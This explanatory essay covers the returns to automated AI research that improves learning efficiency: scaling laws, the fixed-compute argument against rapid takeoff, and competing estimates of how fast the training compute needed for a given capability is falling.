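# Returns to automated AI research that improves how efficiently systems learn

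## What is the difference between knowing more and learning better?

In automated AI research, AI systems help build better AI systems by proposing changes to how a model learns, writing the code, running the experiments and interpreting the results. A successor built this way can outperform its predecessor because it knows more, having taken in more facts and more practice. It can also learn better, gaining more ability from the same chips and data. Forecasters are particularly interested in better learning because a system that learns better may also be a better researcher. If it then improves how its own successor learns, progress could reinforce itself without anyone building another chip. How strong that feedback is, and what might stop it, depends on quantities that researchers can measure.

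### Training, loss and compute

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, large arithmetical formulas whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called *parameters* (or weights). *Training* sets these numbers. Language models are trained on text split into *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that did come next, calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A large model goes through this process for trillions of tokens.

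The *loss* measures the size of the error. If the network gave probability p to the right token, the loss on that token is −ln p, and the model's loss is the average over many tokens. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token. Lower is better, but the loss cannot fall to zero because text isn't perfectly predictable.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual way to estimate it. Processing a token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working back through the network to find each parameter's share of the error takes about twice as many, or 4. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. Running the trained model takes only about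 2N operations per token, because there is no backward step. *Inference compute* is the number of operations spent running a trained model, including any copies of it that do research.

More parameters and more data both lower the loss, regularly enough to fit a formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models at the AI company DeepMind and fitted this *scaling law*:

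L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, the part of text that no amount of learning could guess. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, since even a perfectly trained network of limited size falls short of the ideal. B/D^β is the penalty for having trained on only D tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that come out of the fit. (In later sections the letter A stands for efficiency instead.)

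In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. Because the exponents α and β are so small, returns diminish steeply. Halving both penalties takes about seven times the parameters and seven times the tokens, which together require nearly fifty times the compute.

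DeepMind tested its scaling law by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
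| Penalty for limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Operations per token when running (2N) | 560 billion | 140 billion |

The difference in loss is small, but Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks, by more than 7 percentage points on a large multi-subject exam. The formula treats size and data as independent, and *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) showed that it is inaccurate for models with far too much of one relative to the other. Adding one exponent that lets the two interact cut the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

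### Knowledge and the kinds of efficiency

*Knowledge* here means the facts and skills a trained system already has, in its weights or in notes it can consult. *Learning efficiency* means how much capability a system gains per unit of training compute or per example. In the scaling law, adding parameters and tokens moves a system along a given curve, while a better way to learn changes the curve by shrinking A or B or raising the exponents.

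Learning efficiency has two measures, because compute and data can each run short. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute, counted in operations, needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Hernandez and Brown (2020) argued for this measure in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. *Sample efficiency* is the inverse of the amount of data needed to reach a fixed level of skill. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* offers it as one definition of intelligence.

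The number of training examples a system processes and the compute it uses often change by different amounts, and sometimes in opposite directions. In Hernandez and Brown's data, the image classifier GoogleNet matched an older network, AlexNet, after 11 times fewer passes through the training images. But each pass took about 2.6 times as many operations, so total compute fell only about fourfold. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger language models reach a given loss with fewer examples, though each example takes more compute to process.

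Neither measure covers the compute needed to run a trained model. *Inference efficiency* is useful output per unit of inference compute, at a fixed task and quality. Chinchilla gave better answers than Gopher with a quarter of the operations per token. Developers even sacrifice training efficiency for inference efficiency. Training on around 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers train small models on far more data than that because small models take little compute to run. For automated research, greater inference efficiency means that more copies of the researcher can run on the same chips.

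*Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency with which a lab uses it. Suppose an established training method needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations to reach some level of capability, and a new method needs only 10²⁴. The new method is three times as efficient. If the lab runs it for the full 3 × 10²⁴ operations, it gets the model that the old method would have produced with 9 × 10²⁴, so effective compute has tripled on the same chips.

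*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) builds this idea into the scaling law by replacing N and D with "effective" parameters and "effective" data, which grow as methods improve. A threefold gain split evenly between them is like having 1.7 times the parameters and 1.7 times the tokens. For Chinchilla, it would lower the predicted loss from 1.97 to 1.95. The paper estimates that Chinchilla's better split between size and data was equivalent to two to four times the compute. The calculation assumes that a gain is worth the same multiple at every scale, which is not always true.

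### Hard cases

Board games offer a clear example of the difference between knowledge and learning. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a method by which a network learns a game by playing against itself, given only the rules. With the same architecture and almost the same settings for each game, AlphaZero overtook a champion chess program after four hours of training, a champion program for shogi (Japanese chess) in under two, and an earlier champion Go program after eight. But the team trained a separate network for each game, starting from random parameters each time, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The chess network contains knowledge of chess, and AlphaZero is the way of learning that produced it.

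AlphaZero does not show that a general method is also efficient. For each of the three games it learned, it trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions, or nearly three billion positions counting repeats, and used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate the self-play games. All three games also have fixed rules and perfect information, which makes them an easy test of how widely a learning method applies.

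A model gains knowledge when it reads new documents, whether through further training or by looking them up, but learning from the next document takes it just as much effort. This holds even when the document describes a better training method. A model that has read about an improved optimiser can explain it and program it, but still learns as it did before. Only a successor trained with the new optimiser learns better. Turning such knowledge into better learning takes research and is not automatic. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a few papers on a new technique would teach present models little, since they mastered existing techniques from millions of tutorials, forum answers and code examples.

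*Distillation*, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", mostly moves knowledge from one network to another. The research group Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the teacher's training compute, but the total is 103% when the teacher's own training is included. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared distillation with ordinary training, using models of up to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation gave better students only when the teacher already existed or would serve other purposes too, and then only up to a certain compute budget. When the budget had to cover a new teacher for a single student, ordinary training always gave the better student. A lab that already has the teacher does save compute, and the smaller student also takes less compute to run. These savings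 count as *software progress*, which covers all gains that need no additional chips, but they do not mean that anyone has found a better way to learn from scratch.

Learning within the *context window*, the text a model can take in at one time, is harder to classify. *In-context learning* means picking up a task from examples in that text while the parameters stay fixed. On a set of questions about conversations, GPT-3, the OpenAI model described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. The examples are knowledge, which the model loses when the window clears unless it keeps notes. The ability to learn from them is a skill the model acquired in ordinary training. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) found that in-context learning behaves much like further training of the parameters. However,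 *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes that the learning procedure inside the network can have a different learning rate and different built-in assumptions from the procedure that trained it. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023), GPT-3 got better at learning a type of task after working through several such tasks in the same window, apparently because it had picked up what to expect of them.

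In that last result, the model learned faster because it knew more, and the same thing can happen during training. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained models on English text and then on the programming language Python, and compared them with models trained only on Python. In one small example, the English training had the same effect as multiplying the Python data by about a thousand. Anyone who measured only the Python stage would have reported a very large gain in sample efficiency. Ten times as much Python data cut the multiplier by a factor of six or seven, and for the smallest models with the largest datasets, the English training made performance worse.

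A workable test of whether a system learns better is to start again from random parameters, on a different subject, and count every input. AlphaZero's method passes this test, but the head start from already knowing Python does not. Some improvements fall in between. Carefully filtered training text lowers the compute needed for a given capability, so it counts towards algorithmic efficiency as researchers usually measure it, though the learning method may not have changed.

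### Why forecasts depend on the difference

A more efficient learning method helps with far more subjects than any single new fact. A model that learns the structure of a protein answers questions better about that protein and perhaps a few related ones. A learning method that is three times as efficient can make each later training run equivalent to three old ones, whether the subject is proteins or contract law, and another threefold improvement makes it equivalent to nine. Hernandez and Brown observed that such gains also multiply with gains in hardware. However, a method may suit only certain kinds of data or help only in very large runs.

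Two forecasters can therefore agree on how fast models have improved and still expect different futures. If the improvement came mainly from more and better data, as the Dwarkesh Podcast essay argues, then each new occupation will need its own large stock of examples, and extending the trend assumes that somebody keeps supplying them. If it came from better learning, the trend is better evidence of what a lab could do with the chips and data it already has. Forethought argues that automated researchers working inside a data centre could discover a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does, and that such a method would probably carry over to the rest of the economy, as AlphaZero's carried over from Go to chess. Nobody has yet found such a method, and AlphaZero's results in three board games are only modest support for the claim.

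## What does the fixed-compute argument rule out, and what does it leave open?

The *fixed-compute argument* holds that AI cannot improve rapidly because its stock of chips cannot grow rapidly. Its target is a *rapid takeoff*, in which AI systems go from roughly matching human researchers to far surpassing them within months. In its general form it runs like this:

1. How capable an AI system is depends on how much compute its developers use.
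2. Chips, and the power to run them, take years to add.
3. Automated AI researchers, however good, cannot cut those years to months.
4. So automating AI research will not lead to a rapid takeoff.

Good evidence supports the premise about chips and power. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, data centres that draw more than a gigawatt, and may hold over a million AI chips, typically take several years to build. Meta's Hyperion cluster has a lead time of four to five years. The developer Crusoe aimed to bring its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts two years after construction began. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years.

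The world's stock of chips is growing fast, so "fixed" is an exaggeration. In October, the research firm SemiAnalysis (2026) estimated that data centres totalling 60 gigawatts were under construction, and it expected 50 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027 alone. But this growth follows plans made some time ago, and a research breakthrough today would do little to make next year's data centres open sooner. A single lab has more freedom than the world as a whole because it can rent chips or move them from serving customers to training. A lab that trains on a quarter of its chips could quadruple its training compute by moving the rest over, but it could do so only once.

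### Who makes the argument

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the most cautious version of the fixed-compute argument. Feedback loops often produce explosive growth for a while, as with smartphone sales from 2010 to about 2015, but each eventually meets a limiting factor. The essay suggests that this factor may be computing hardware for AI.

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, whose author has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, is more confident. It argues that any one of five limits (compute, algorithms, data, scientific progress and the predictability of the world) is enough to end exponential growth. On compute, it points to the slowing of Moore's law, the decades-long trend of transistor counts on chips doubling about every two years.

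Tim Dettmers, a professor known for methods that make AI models cheaper to train and run, goes furthest. In his essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that steady progress in any system takes exponentially growing resources. He thinks the performance per dollar of graphics processing units (GPUs), the main chips for AI, peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from one-off features, such as lower-precision arithmetic, that are nearly used up. Because a self-improving AI would also need exponentially growing resources, he expects it to fill gaps in what AI can do but not to advance the most capable systems.

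### Efficiency times compute

The general argument's conclusion doesn't follow from its premises alone. Capability depends, at least roughly, on effective compute, A × C, where C is the physical compute in a training run and A is how efficiently the lab uses it. The premises about chips and power limit growth in C but not growth in A. Fixing C therefore limits capability only if A is also fixed.

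Suppose a lab's cluster performs 10²⁰ useful operations per second, and training its best model takes 90 days. The lab then finds a method that triples A. It buys no chips, and it can use the gain in several ways:

| | Old method | Same model, sooner | Better model, same time | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (A) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Training time | 90 days | 30 days | 90 days | 45 days |
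| Operations performed (C) | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Effective compute (A × C) | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |

Developers use efficiency gains in both ways. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes OpenAI's move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo as mostly a way to get the same performance faster and at lower cost. It also points out that efficiency gains matter for regulation, because many proposed rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Once A has tripled, a model trained with just under that amount matches one that would previously have needed three times as much.

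By the corrected Chinchilla scaling law, tripling effective compute, with the gain spread evenly over model size and data, removes only about 18% of the avoidable part of the loss. Halving that part would take between three and four triplings. Dettmers has these diminishing returns in mind, and he is right that something has to grow exponentially to sustain progress. But a series of improvements in A, each multiplying the last, is also exponential growth. Whether researchers can keep finding such improvements is a separate question from how many chips they have.

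The choice between a shorter run and a larger effective budget also affects how progress could accelerate. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks toward zero. That cannot happen if every round takes 90 days, however large the gains. Now suppose A triples in every round and the lab halves its training time each time, as in the last column of the table. The runs take 90 days, then 45, then 22.5, and all of them together take less than 180 days, even though each model gets one and a half times the effective compute of the one before. A fixed C allows this. But ten such rounds would need A to rise nearly 60,000-fold, and the example assumes that the lab can find those gains in less and less time.

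The argument rules out a takeoff that relies on scale alone. Forethought describes GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2, and automated researchers could not repeat that kind of step in a few months if it required many times more chips. A takeoff would instead have to come mostly from efficiency. In a forecasting model published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, an AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks needs about 10,000 times the effective compute of one that can do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. If a lab's physical compute triples during that transition, efficiency, A, has to rise by a factor of about 3,300.

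### The version about knowledge

Another version of the argument concerns how fast models can learn what researchers discover. A discovery becomes part of a model's own skills only when someone trains the model on it. A fixed stock of chips can process only so many training tokens per month, even though automated researchers may think and write far faster than people. At 6 operations per parameter per token, the cluster in the example can train a trillion-parameter model on about 43 trillion tokens in 30 days, and better researchers do not raise that number.

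*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) develops this version in detail. Language models produce text at 100 to 1,000 times human speed, but they acquire what the essay calls deep skills only when a developer builds the next model, which takes weeks to months. Humans are not the main cause of that delay, so removing them does not shorten it much. Smaller models would train faster, but they would probably lack the skills to do the research. Hardware that generates text faster does not reduce the number of operations that training takes. The essay therefore predicts that models will automate their own development between 2028 and 2032 without an immediate takeoff. The takeoff might not happen until robots that build robots have expanded compute a thousandfold, by 2050 at the latest.

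According to the essay, this upper bound could fail if a new method let models learn deep skills quickly. Such a method could start a takeoff at any moment, and existing compute would probably be enough to carry it a long way. The title's twenty years apply only if nobody finds one. In the discussion below the essay, its author gives a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032.

This version of the argument has the same gap as the general one. Chips limit how many tokens a model can process in a month, but how much it learns from each token depends on the method. If a new method taught a model the same skill with a third of the tokens, using the same compute per token, the model would learn as much from the cluster's 43 trillion tokens as it now would from about 130 trillion. Recent history gives some reason to doubt that this will happen soon. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay on data finds little clear progress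 in the sample efficiency of training over the last few years, and adds that developers had to scale up compute to produce their better data. If so, a fixed stock of chips limits both how much better data developers can produce and how fast a model can learn from it.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, argues for a more basic limit on inference, which here means drawing conclusions, not running a model. Every conclusion has to build on earlier ones, so even a perfect learner that starts from nothing needs some minimum number of steps. An answer can also be out of practical reach even when the data contains it. In the essay's example, a map contains everything needed to find the shortest route through a couple of hundred cities, but checking every route would take longer than the universe will last.

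There probably is such a minimum, but the essay does not estimate it, so we can't learn from the essay how far today's training is above it. The example of the cities also supports the opposite view. Checking every route is hopeless, but mathematicians have used cleverer methods to find provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities. *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects more generally that arguments from computational difficulty describe how the computation needed grows with the size of the problem, but leave out constant factors, extra resources and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

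Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes a similar-sounding argument about data rather than chips. Reed thinks that an isolated data centre full of automated researchers would not become good at most work outside coding, because the data it would need to practise on does not exist. He suspects, for example, that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most, and a tenfold or hundredfold gain in sample efficiency does not help when there is no relevant data. If Reed is right, unlimited compute would not solve the problem either.

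### Are brains and chips already near their limits?

The fixed-compute argument would work if there were independent reasons to think that A cannot rise much. Dettmers offers one such reason by arguing that brains and digital computers are both close to physical limits.

Dettmers starts from the fact that a computer has to move information as well as calculate with it. As transistors shrink, calculating takes fewer resources, while moving data takes more by comparison, and memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. The *transformer*, the network design behind today's language models, combines a simple way of processing information locally with a simple way of pooling it from further away. Dettmers considers it "close to physically optimal" and expects even a superintelligence to improve little on it. He argues that brains have also reached a limit, because a pregnant woman has to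 feed two of them and the human gut could not extract enough energy if they were any larger.

Dan Fu, who leads work at Together AI on the low-level programs that run on GPUs, wrote a reply, and the two later discussed their essays on the podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his main figures. State-of-the-art training runs often use only about 20% of the operations their chips could perform, and running a trained model often uses less than 10%. Raising the training figure to 100% would make training five times as fast, and raising it to 40% would make it twice as fast. Some of that gain may be unattainable because, as Dettmers points out, a chip's advertised peak speed includes operations that its memory cannot supply with data. Still, training at a fifth of peak speed suggests that engineers have room to improve.

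Higher chip utilization increases the number of operations a cluster performs, so it raises C in the notation above, but utilization can never exceed 100%. Algorithmic efficiency concerns how many operations a model needs, and we can infer little about that from the transformer's physical efficiency. Chinchilla and Gopher were both transformers, yet Chinchilla made much better use of its training compute.

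Dettmers's own work contains another example, described in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026). He tried to get a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to fix real software bugs from a benchmark called SWE-bench. At first it solved almost none. He noticed that it often miscopied function names, so he wrote a program that matched each wrong name to the nearest real one. That raised the score to 7%. Making sure that the model's commands always ended properly raised it to 14%, and similar fixes raised it to 24%, just short of the 25% that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at the time. The gains came from the software around the model. He might call this filling gaps, and a lab can fill each gap only once, but it brought a small model almost level with a leading one on this test. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* itself names software innovation as a threat to the value of large hardware investments, because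 a small company that innovates "beyond scale" might build the best model.

The comparison with brains also helps the sceptic less than it first seems to. The limit on what a pregnant woman can eat does not apply to a data centre. And if the brain is close to physical limits, its low power use suggests that today's AI is nowhere near them. In replies to readers of *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, its author made much the same point, arguing that the brain runs on 12 watts while OpenAI uses whole server farms, so there must be huge gains to be had somewhere, mostly in training. One reader argued that scaling laws describe particular algorithms, and that humans, who learn from far less data, prove that better ones exist. The author agreed that the section on algorithms was the weakest, but replied that evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance, in which case a newborn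 is a poor comparison for an untrained network. The author added that people have worked on neural networks for decades and slow hardware gave them good reason to look for large savings, so it would be surprising if they had missed many.

Estimates of the hardware that human-level AI would require are correspondingly uncertain. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives a 75% chance that a single high-end consumer GPU of January 2023 could run human-level AI, after a few years of work to make the algorithm more efficient. That is one person's judgement, and it covers running such a system, not training it. But anyone who claims that existing hardware is close to its limit has to explain why this estimate is wrong.

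### What would restore the argument

The physical case does not show that A is near a ceiling, nor does its failure show that A is about to rise, because the premises about chips and power give no reason to expect either a fast or a slow rise. They would all still be true if A stayed flat for ten years or grew tenfold in one. Forethought writes that if a software intelligence explosion is possible, hardware constraints are irrelevant to whether AI could become extremely powerful very quickly. That is correct, but the dispute is over whether such an explosion is possible, and settling it takes evidence about A.

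The fixed-compute argument would hold after all if A depended on compute. This could happen if some better methods help only in very large training runs, because a lab with a fixed stock of chips could not benefit from them. In the discussion of *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, one participant attributes more than 90% of algorithmic progress to growing compute, and another notes that the transformer would have been useless before computers were fast enough to run it. Forethought accepts that such an effect could prevent a software intelligence explosion.

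Compute could also hold A back because researchers need experiments to find better methods, and those experiments run on the same chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how the pace of research might then approach a maximum that no number of automated researchers could exceed, however clever or fast they were.

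## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

Central estimates suggest that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 2.5 to 20 each year, and the error ranges are wider still. All of these estimates include the combined effects of better learning methods, better data and anything else that lowers the compute required.

### From a fall in compute to a yearly rate

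Suppose that one lab needs 10²⁵ operations to reach some level of capability, and that 18 months later another lab needs only 10²⁴. The requirement has fallen tenfold in 1.5 years. To turn this into a yearly rate:

yearly factor = (old compute / new compute)^(1/years) = 10^(1/1.5) ≈ 4.6

Economists often prefer to express the factor as its natural logarithm, in *log points*, because log points from different causes can be added. Here the rate is ln 4.6, or about 1.5 log points a year, so the requirement halves about every five and a half months (ln 2 divided by 1.5 per year).

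*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That averages to a factor of about 2.6 per year (700^(1/7)), or a halving every nine months.

This is the simplest estimate available because the target is fixed. But the 700-fold figure is for training time, which also falls when programmers keep the chips busier, even if the number of operations stays the same. Compute may therefore have fallen less than 700-fold. On the other hand, GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and its loss on ordinary text does not measure the reasoning and coding skills that developers have since worked hardest to improve.

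### Tracking the least compute that reaches a level

For most skills, no single test covers such a long period. A benchmark that is hard enough for today's models gives older ones a score near zero, and a benchmark that suited the older models is now too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that

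score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Since many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, the fit can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. On this scale the original GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

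With a common scale, estimating the yearly fall takes four steps:

1. Choose a narrow band of capability, such as 0.8 to 1.1.
2. Find the earliest model in the band that has a training compute estimate.
3. Move forward in time, keeping each model that reached the band with less compute than every model before it.
4. Plot the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates and fit a straight line. Its slope is the yearly fall in log points.

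Ho, Denain and colleagues applied this method to ten bands and got estimates from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of 10. The two largest estimates, 300 and 400, came from overlapping bands, so they are not independent evidence. The estimates for the two most capable bands were both 2. The team considered the method quite unreliable and used it only to check their main result.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used the same approach and found a faster fall. The median slope was 16-fold per year, so the compute needed halved about every three months. Taking other research into account, Scher expected a roughly 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. "Catch-up" progress means reaching a capability that some earlier model already had, which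 may be easier than reaching a new one.

A single pair of models can badly distort a fitted line. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out in the summer of 2025, about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. OpenAI was probably already more efficient than xAI. If the gap instead came from a month of progress in AI methods, the same rate over a year would cut the compute needed by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, which is implausible.

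### Fitting capability to compute and date

The other approach uses all the models at once. The researcher fits a formula that relates capability to compute and date, then calculates how much of the improvement the date explains after allowing for compute.

The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, applies this to language models from 2012 to 2023. They let the effective parameters and data in their scaling law grow by a constant percentage each year, and fitted the law to 231 models tested on three standard collections of text. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3), which later papers usually round to 3. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a similar median halving time of 7.8 months.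 After an update to the data, Epoch AI gives a much wider interval for the yearly factor, from 1.5 to 64.

Extended over nine years, the trend implies that methods from 2023 were about 22,000 times as efficient as those from 2014. The team observed no gain as large as 10,000 times in their data. They point out that few early researchers had enough compute to train a model large enough for such a comparison, so the missing observation doesn't refute the trend, but it does make the 22,000-fold figure an extrapolation.

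For their main estimate in 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues used the capability scale instead of loss, with a simpler formula:

C = k ln F + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability each extra log point of compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Comparing models of different sizes within Meta's LLaMA families, where each family uses the same methods and data, gave an average k of 0.168. This value was then used to calculate b for every other model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same rise in capability from compute alone would take 0.297/0.168 = 1.77 log points a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

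By the same numbers, efficiency gains on fixed training compute would add 0.3 units a year and take almost two years to cover the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The most capable models gained about 0.55 units a year, with compute growing as well. This comparison assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale and would have continued without the extra compute.

The estimate is very sensitive to k. The LLaMA 2 models give k = 0.20, which implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 4 a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give k = 0.12 and a factor of 20. A lower k means that extra compute appears to add less capability, so efficiency must account for more of the observed progress. The team could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 was so different. Across the three model families, the possible range was a factor of 1 to 50 a year.

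They also estimated k from all models together and got only 2.7 times a year, which is probably too low. Later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line fitted to all of them attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. Adding the release date to the regression should correct for this, but it gave 20 times a year, with an interval of 7 to 40. The two effects are hard to separate in the data because compute and methods have improved together for so long.

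In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used a measure of capability closer to practical work, the *time horizon* estimated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. By comparing different sizes of Llama 3.1 and of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, they found that the time horizon grows roughly as compute to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute lets a model handle tasks about 2.8 times as long.

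Rounded figures show how this leads to a rate of efficiency progress:

| Step | Log points a year |
|---|---|
| Time horizon doubles every seven months | 1.19 |
| Growth in effective compute needed to explain that (1.19 / 0.454) | 2.62 |
| Growth in physical training compute, at 4.5 times a year | 1.50 |
| Remainder, which is efficiency (2.62 − 1.50) | 1.11 |

A rate of 1.11 log points is a factor of 3 a year. With their own sample of models, Whitfill and colleagues got 1.265 log points, or a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 37. The upper end is so high because the calculation divides by a small and uncertain number. If the exponent were 0.35 instead of 0.454, the rounded example would give a factor of 6.6 a year instead of 3.

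### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Capability held fixed | Yearly factor | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | GPT-2's loss (training time) | 2.6 | none given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizon | 3.5 | 2 to 37 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | Benchmark scale | 6 | 1 to 50 (across model families) |
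| The same, k from all models | Benchmark scale | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 (95%) |
| The same, least compute in each band | Benchmark scale | 10 | 2 to 400 (across bands) |
| The same, regression on compute and date | Benchmark scale | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) |
| Scher, for MIRI | Benchmark scale | 16 (median) | 2 to 200 (80%, around his forecast of 20) |

Anson Ho, lead author of the 2025 paper and a joint first author of the 2024 one, weighed most of this evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. His best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, counting all training compute. He added that his guess could easily change.

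Two other pieces of evidence point to a lower number. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a large multi-subject exam for the same training compute. Anson Ho estimates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year from how scores on that exam rise with compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about 4 times a year in 2025. This was only a guess, but he knows how much compute his own company uses, which outside researchers mostly have to estimate.

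For the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, a rate of around 3 times a year is reasonably well supported, because the GPT-2 figure and the 2024 study reach it by very different methods. A rate of 10 times a year for the whole of training is possible but much less certain. Compounded over three years, the lower rate would reduce the compute a lab needs to 1/27 of the original amount, and the higher rate would reduce it to 1/1,000.

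Research from the second half of 2026 has not settled the matter. In their September paper, Cunningham and colleagues use the 2024 rate of 3 times a year in their calculations and say that data on training compute since 2024 would help most. Apart from the GPT-2 figure, the measured rates therefore describe progress up to 2025.

### Why the estimates disagree

Leading developers often do not disclose how much compute they used, so researchers have to estimate it from clues such as cluster size and training time. Errors in these estimates distort the calculated rate of decline. Suppose the compute needed really falls threefold in one year, but researchers put the earlier model's compute at twice its real value and the later model's at half. They will report a twelvefold fall. If the two models were only six months apart, the same errors would multiply the yearly rate by 16 instead of 4.

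With enough models, such errors would tend to cancel out, but the bands in the 2025 study held only 6 to 12 models each, and a line could be fitted to as few as three. Anson Ho mentions one line that implied the compute needed was falling 30,000-fold a year. Taking the median of many lines limits the effect of extreme results but does not correct a flaw that most of the lines share.

Differences between laboratories affect both approaches. Comparing Grok 4 with GPT-5, for example, can make a gap between two companies look like progress over time. The 2024 formula treats all labs as equally efficient on any given date. If the labs with the best methods also tend to have the most compute, the fit can attribute the effect of their methods to compute, while other patterns can cause the opposite error. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the 2024 estimate substantially in either direction,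 and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

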